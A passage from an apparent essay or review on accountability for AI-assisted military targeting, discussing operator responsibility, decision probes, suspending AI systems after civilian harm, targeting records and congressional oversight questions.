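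Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Devitt writes, incorrectly, that a judge held the driver solely liable. The outcome still fits Devitt's argument fairly well, because people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails and Uber had removed the colleague who might have noticed the danger. But a lieutenant whose screen shows an empty road would have a much better excuse than the driver, who, Devitt accepts, could have prevented the crash by watching the road.

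The 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz, which killed 42 people, is a closer military example. Devitt cites an account in which the military punished twelve of the sixteen personnel involved, with measures including reprimands, retraining and removal from command. Devitt complains that nobody at higher levels took responsibility for the systems that led to the attack. But one of the twelve was a general, so the blame reached above the aircrew and the soldiers on the ground.

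Operators can also feel more responsible than they should. Some watch their targets closely enough to feel a connection with them, and suffer afterwards from having killed them. Devitt cites a 2019 Air Force study that found post-traumatic stress disorder in about 6 percent of drone pilots, and stresses that most do not develop it. Devitt suggests using AI to limit how much disturbing footage each person sees. This could help with damage assessments after a strike, but it would be risky before one, because the footage withheld from an operator may show a family.

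### Decision responsibility probes

Devitt proposes a way to find "cooked" operators before anything goes wrong. It builds on the critical decision method, which researchers already use to take someone back through an incident and ask about each decision. Devitt adds questions about responsibility, freedom to decide and ability to decide. After an exercise, a researcher might ask a lieutenant, "At what decision points did you feel responsible?", and then ask exactly when that feeling stopped. Other tests would measure how well the lieutenant understood the situation.

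If ten lieutenants all said they stopped feeling free to decide when the three plans appeared, designers would know which part of the software to change. But Devitt offers the probes as a starting point for research, not as a method proven in trials. The probes also measure what people feel, which may differ from what those people could have done. Devitt cites research suggesting that humanlike machines make people feel less responsible for failures, so an operator might report feeling little responsibility for a decision that was entirely theirs.

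A proper trial could give some lieutenants a realistic chance to spot civilians and others almost none. If the lieutenants with a realistic chance felt more responsible, the probes would be measuring something useful. If both groups felt equally responsible, the military should not use the answers to decide who deserves blame.

Devitt also adapts an Australian workplace safety scorecard, which lists ways that AI can harm the people who work with it. One risk is that an organisation will use a tool for something it was not designed to do. In Devitt's military example, forces take a program built to warn them about passing civilians and use it to target everyone who moves in the area. The operator might not know that the program's purpose had changed.

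### Pauses, records and questions for Congress

Hudson proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should automatically suspend the AI system involved from comparable missions. An independent group would then review the data and the approvals, and the government would have to explain the system's role publicly. Hudson bases this on a software engineering practice in which a company stops releasing new features if its service fails too often. Hudson adds that the Red Cross has recommended retesting or suspending military AI when concerns arise about its safety or legality.

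The obvious military objection to a pause is that delay kills people. A launcher that survives because of the pause might fire on a city, and staff working without the software might make more mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that forces make two serious mistakes in every 100 strikes with the software and three without it. A pause that lasts for 100 strikes then causes one extra mistake. If the review lowers the software's rate from two to one, the next 100 strikes with it produce one fewer mistake, which offsets the extra one. If the review finds nothing to fix, nothing offsets the extra mistake. If staff already make fewer mistakes without the software, the pause reduces mistakes immediately.

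The objection is much weaker for fixed targets than for urgent ones, so the scope of the pause matters. Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all the American strikes on Iran, so suspending the whole system could have halted most of the campaign. A narrower pause could have covered only fixed targets with old records. Any rule would also need a quick, independent test of the evidence, because an enemy might fake an incident to stop the attacks.

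Better records would be less disruptive. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a Senate committee's draft of the defence bill, which would require autonomous systems to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses. The draft would rely on the Pentagon's testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

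Records can also make scapegoating easier. If a log contains only the lieutenant's name and the time of approval, the lieutenant is the only person it identifies after a disaster. The log should also show which plans the software rejected, how old the images were, who chose the settings and how long the lieutenant had to decide. A one-way drone destroys any records it carries, so the network would have to save most of this information before launch.

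Congress could ask for much of the same information. In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) want legislators to question Pentagon officials about AI in targeting and the safeguards against civilian harm. Legislators could usefully ask how often commanders reject every plan the software offers. A rate close to zero could mean that the plans are excellent or that commanders aren't reading them. To find out, the Pentagon could slip a few plans with a clear error, such as a strike on a marked clinic, into an exercise and count how many of them commanders approve.
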